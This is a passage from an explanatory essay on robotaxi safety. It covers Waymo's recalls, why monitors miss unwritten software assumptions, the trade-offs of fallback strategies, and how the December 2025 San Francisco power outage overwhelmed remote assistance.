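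A count of entries isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. There were 13 listed entries in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but an outsider who doesn't know how many closures the fleet passed in each period can't tell whether the fix cut the rate by 90% or not at all. If the entries have many separate causes, as in the heavy tail, even perfectly fixing every cause found in May would have left most of the risk.

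Waymo's school bus recall may be a second case of a repair that did not work. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because its cars had passed school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed, since most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the update. The success of a recall is also an assumption, and it is easy to monitor because the developer already knows which event to count.

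### Deviations that no monitor catches

The November recall for manual traffic control began with a collision in May. According to Tiền Phong, a Waymo car correctly recognised and obeyed a police officer's signal to stop at an intersection. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the space in front of it cleared, the car drove off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the ones blocking its view. Waymo found that the software had not retained the officer's instruction while he was out of sight. It completed an update on 6 November and has identified no other collision with this cause.

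The assumption was roughly that an instruction ends when the car can no longer detect the person who gave it. Probably no engineer ever wrote that down, and none would have approved it. A monitor can only measure an assumption that someone has written down, so it can't catch one that exists only as a side effect of how the software stores what it detects. A broader monitor, such as one that counts every time the car starts moving against an officer's signal, might have caught it, but only if the developer had thought to check whether the car still obeyed the signal after the officer disappeared from view.

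Like a test, a monitor can't reveal an error if it misses the same things as the car. For example, a second detector won't reveal that the car overlooks cones lying on their sides if it overlooks them too. Outside reports help find such errors, but they arrive mostly after something dramatic has happened.

Some wrong assumptions have no observable effect until they cause harm. Every morning for a year, a car can pass a queue of vehicles outside a school slightly too fast to stop if a child stepped out. If no child does, the logs will record only a lawful speed and an empty lane. The developer could count how often the car would have been unable to stop for a child at the edge of each hidden area, but this only tests the planner against a chosen limit and doesn't show whether children ever appear there.

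Finally, the first deviation can hurt somebody, so monitors work best where harmless deviations greatly outnumber harmful ones. A car may wrongly enter an empty closed lane many times without hitting anyone, but a network that mistakes a rare kind of person for open road may make no harmless errors before it injures someone.

### Slowing, stopping, asking and staying away

When a car meets something it can't handle, it needs a fallback within seconds. It can slow down, stop, or ask a remote person for advice. The operator can also narrow the ODD, which keeps the whole fleet out of the situation. Each of these measures moves the risk somewhere else and sometimes adds to it.

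Slowing down gives the car more time and reduces the force of an impact, but on a freeway it also makes the car an obstacle. If a robotaxi slows to 40 km/h in an open lane and a driver 60 m behind is doing 105 km/h, the gap shrinks by 18 m every second and closes in 3.3 seconds. Slowing makes more sense inside a closed lane, because workers may be nearby and there is little traffic behind. It is the wrong response to deep water, as Waymo's flood recall showed.

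Stopping keeps a car from running into anyone, but a stopped car can block a junction, an ambulance or a fire engine, and the place where it first detects a problem is often a bad place to stop. The Zoox robotaxi that drove into smoke in June stopped inside a fire scene.

Remote assistance lets the car use human judgement, which is valuable for interpreting a fireman's gesture or a hand-written sign. It requires a working radio link and an available person, and it takes seconds or minutes. The car has to slow or stop while it waits, which exposes it to the hazards of stopping. Remote staff also see the scene through the car's sensors, which may be what is failing.

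Narrowing the ODD is the most thorough fallback, because a car that is off the road can't drive into a flood. In November 2026 Waymo suspended its Bay Area service ahead of forecast storms, after several cars had stalled in heavy rain the week before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The same approach would work for planned roadworks if the list of closures were complete, but not for a police traffic break that began a minute ago. A freeway ban also moves some trips to city streets, which have lower speeds but more pedestrians, and some to human drivers.

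### The power outage of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo had planned for dark signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society quotes Waymo as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and delayed the answers.

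The cars waited where they were. Some stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, and others stood in the middle of intersections while traffic swerved around them (Fortune, 2025). ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, though one car can account for several. According to the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

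The fallback had worked on ordinary days because few cars needed it at once. Suppose 20 remote staff each answer one request a minute, so together they can handle 1,200 an hour. At 300 requests an hour, hardly any car waits. If an outage raises requests to 1,500 an hour, the queue grows by 300 every hour, and after two hours the next car waits half an hour for an answer. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a familiar mistake. Planners who staff for the average assume that cars get into difficulty independently, but a power cut causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once.

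Stanford CIS noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is hard if the system handles every car's request separately. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

An assumption monitor could have helped in the first minutes. The written assumption would be that a car asking for confirmation gets an answer within 30 seconds. The monitor would track the waiting time and, if it exceeded that limit, stop more cars from being sent into the dark district while the queue was still short. This would work for any cause that made many cars ask at once, so nobody would have to foresee a substation fire.

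After the outage, Waymo announced an update to let its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". Fewer requests for remote help mean shorter queues, but a car that has misjudged a junction is then also less likely to request help. Six months later, the freeway remedy instead made more remote assistance available. Both changes are defensible, since cars cross four-way stops slowly but may be travelling fast among road workers. However, they leave the company dependent on remote staff in situations where several cars have tended to get into trouble on the same night.
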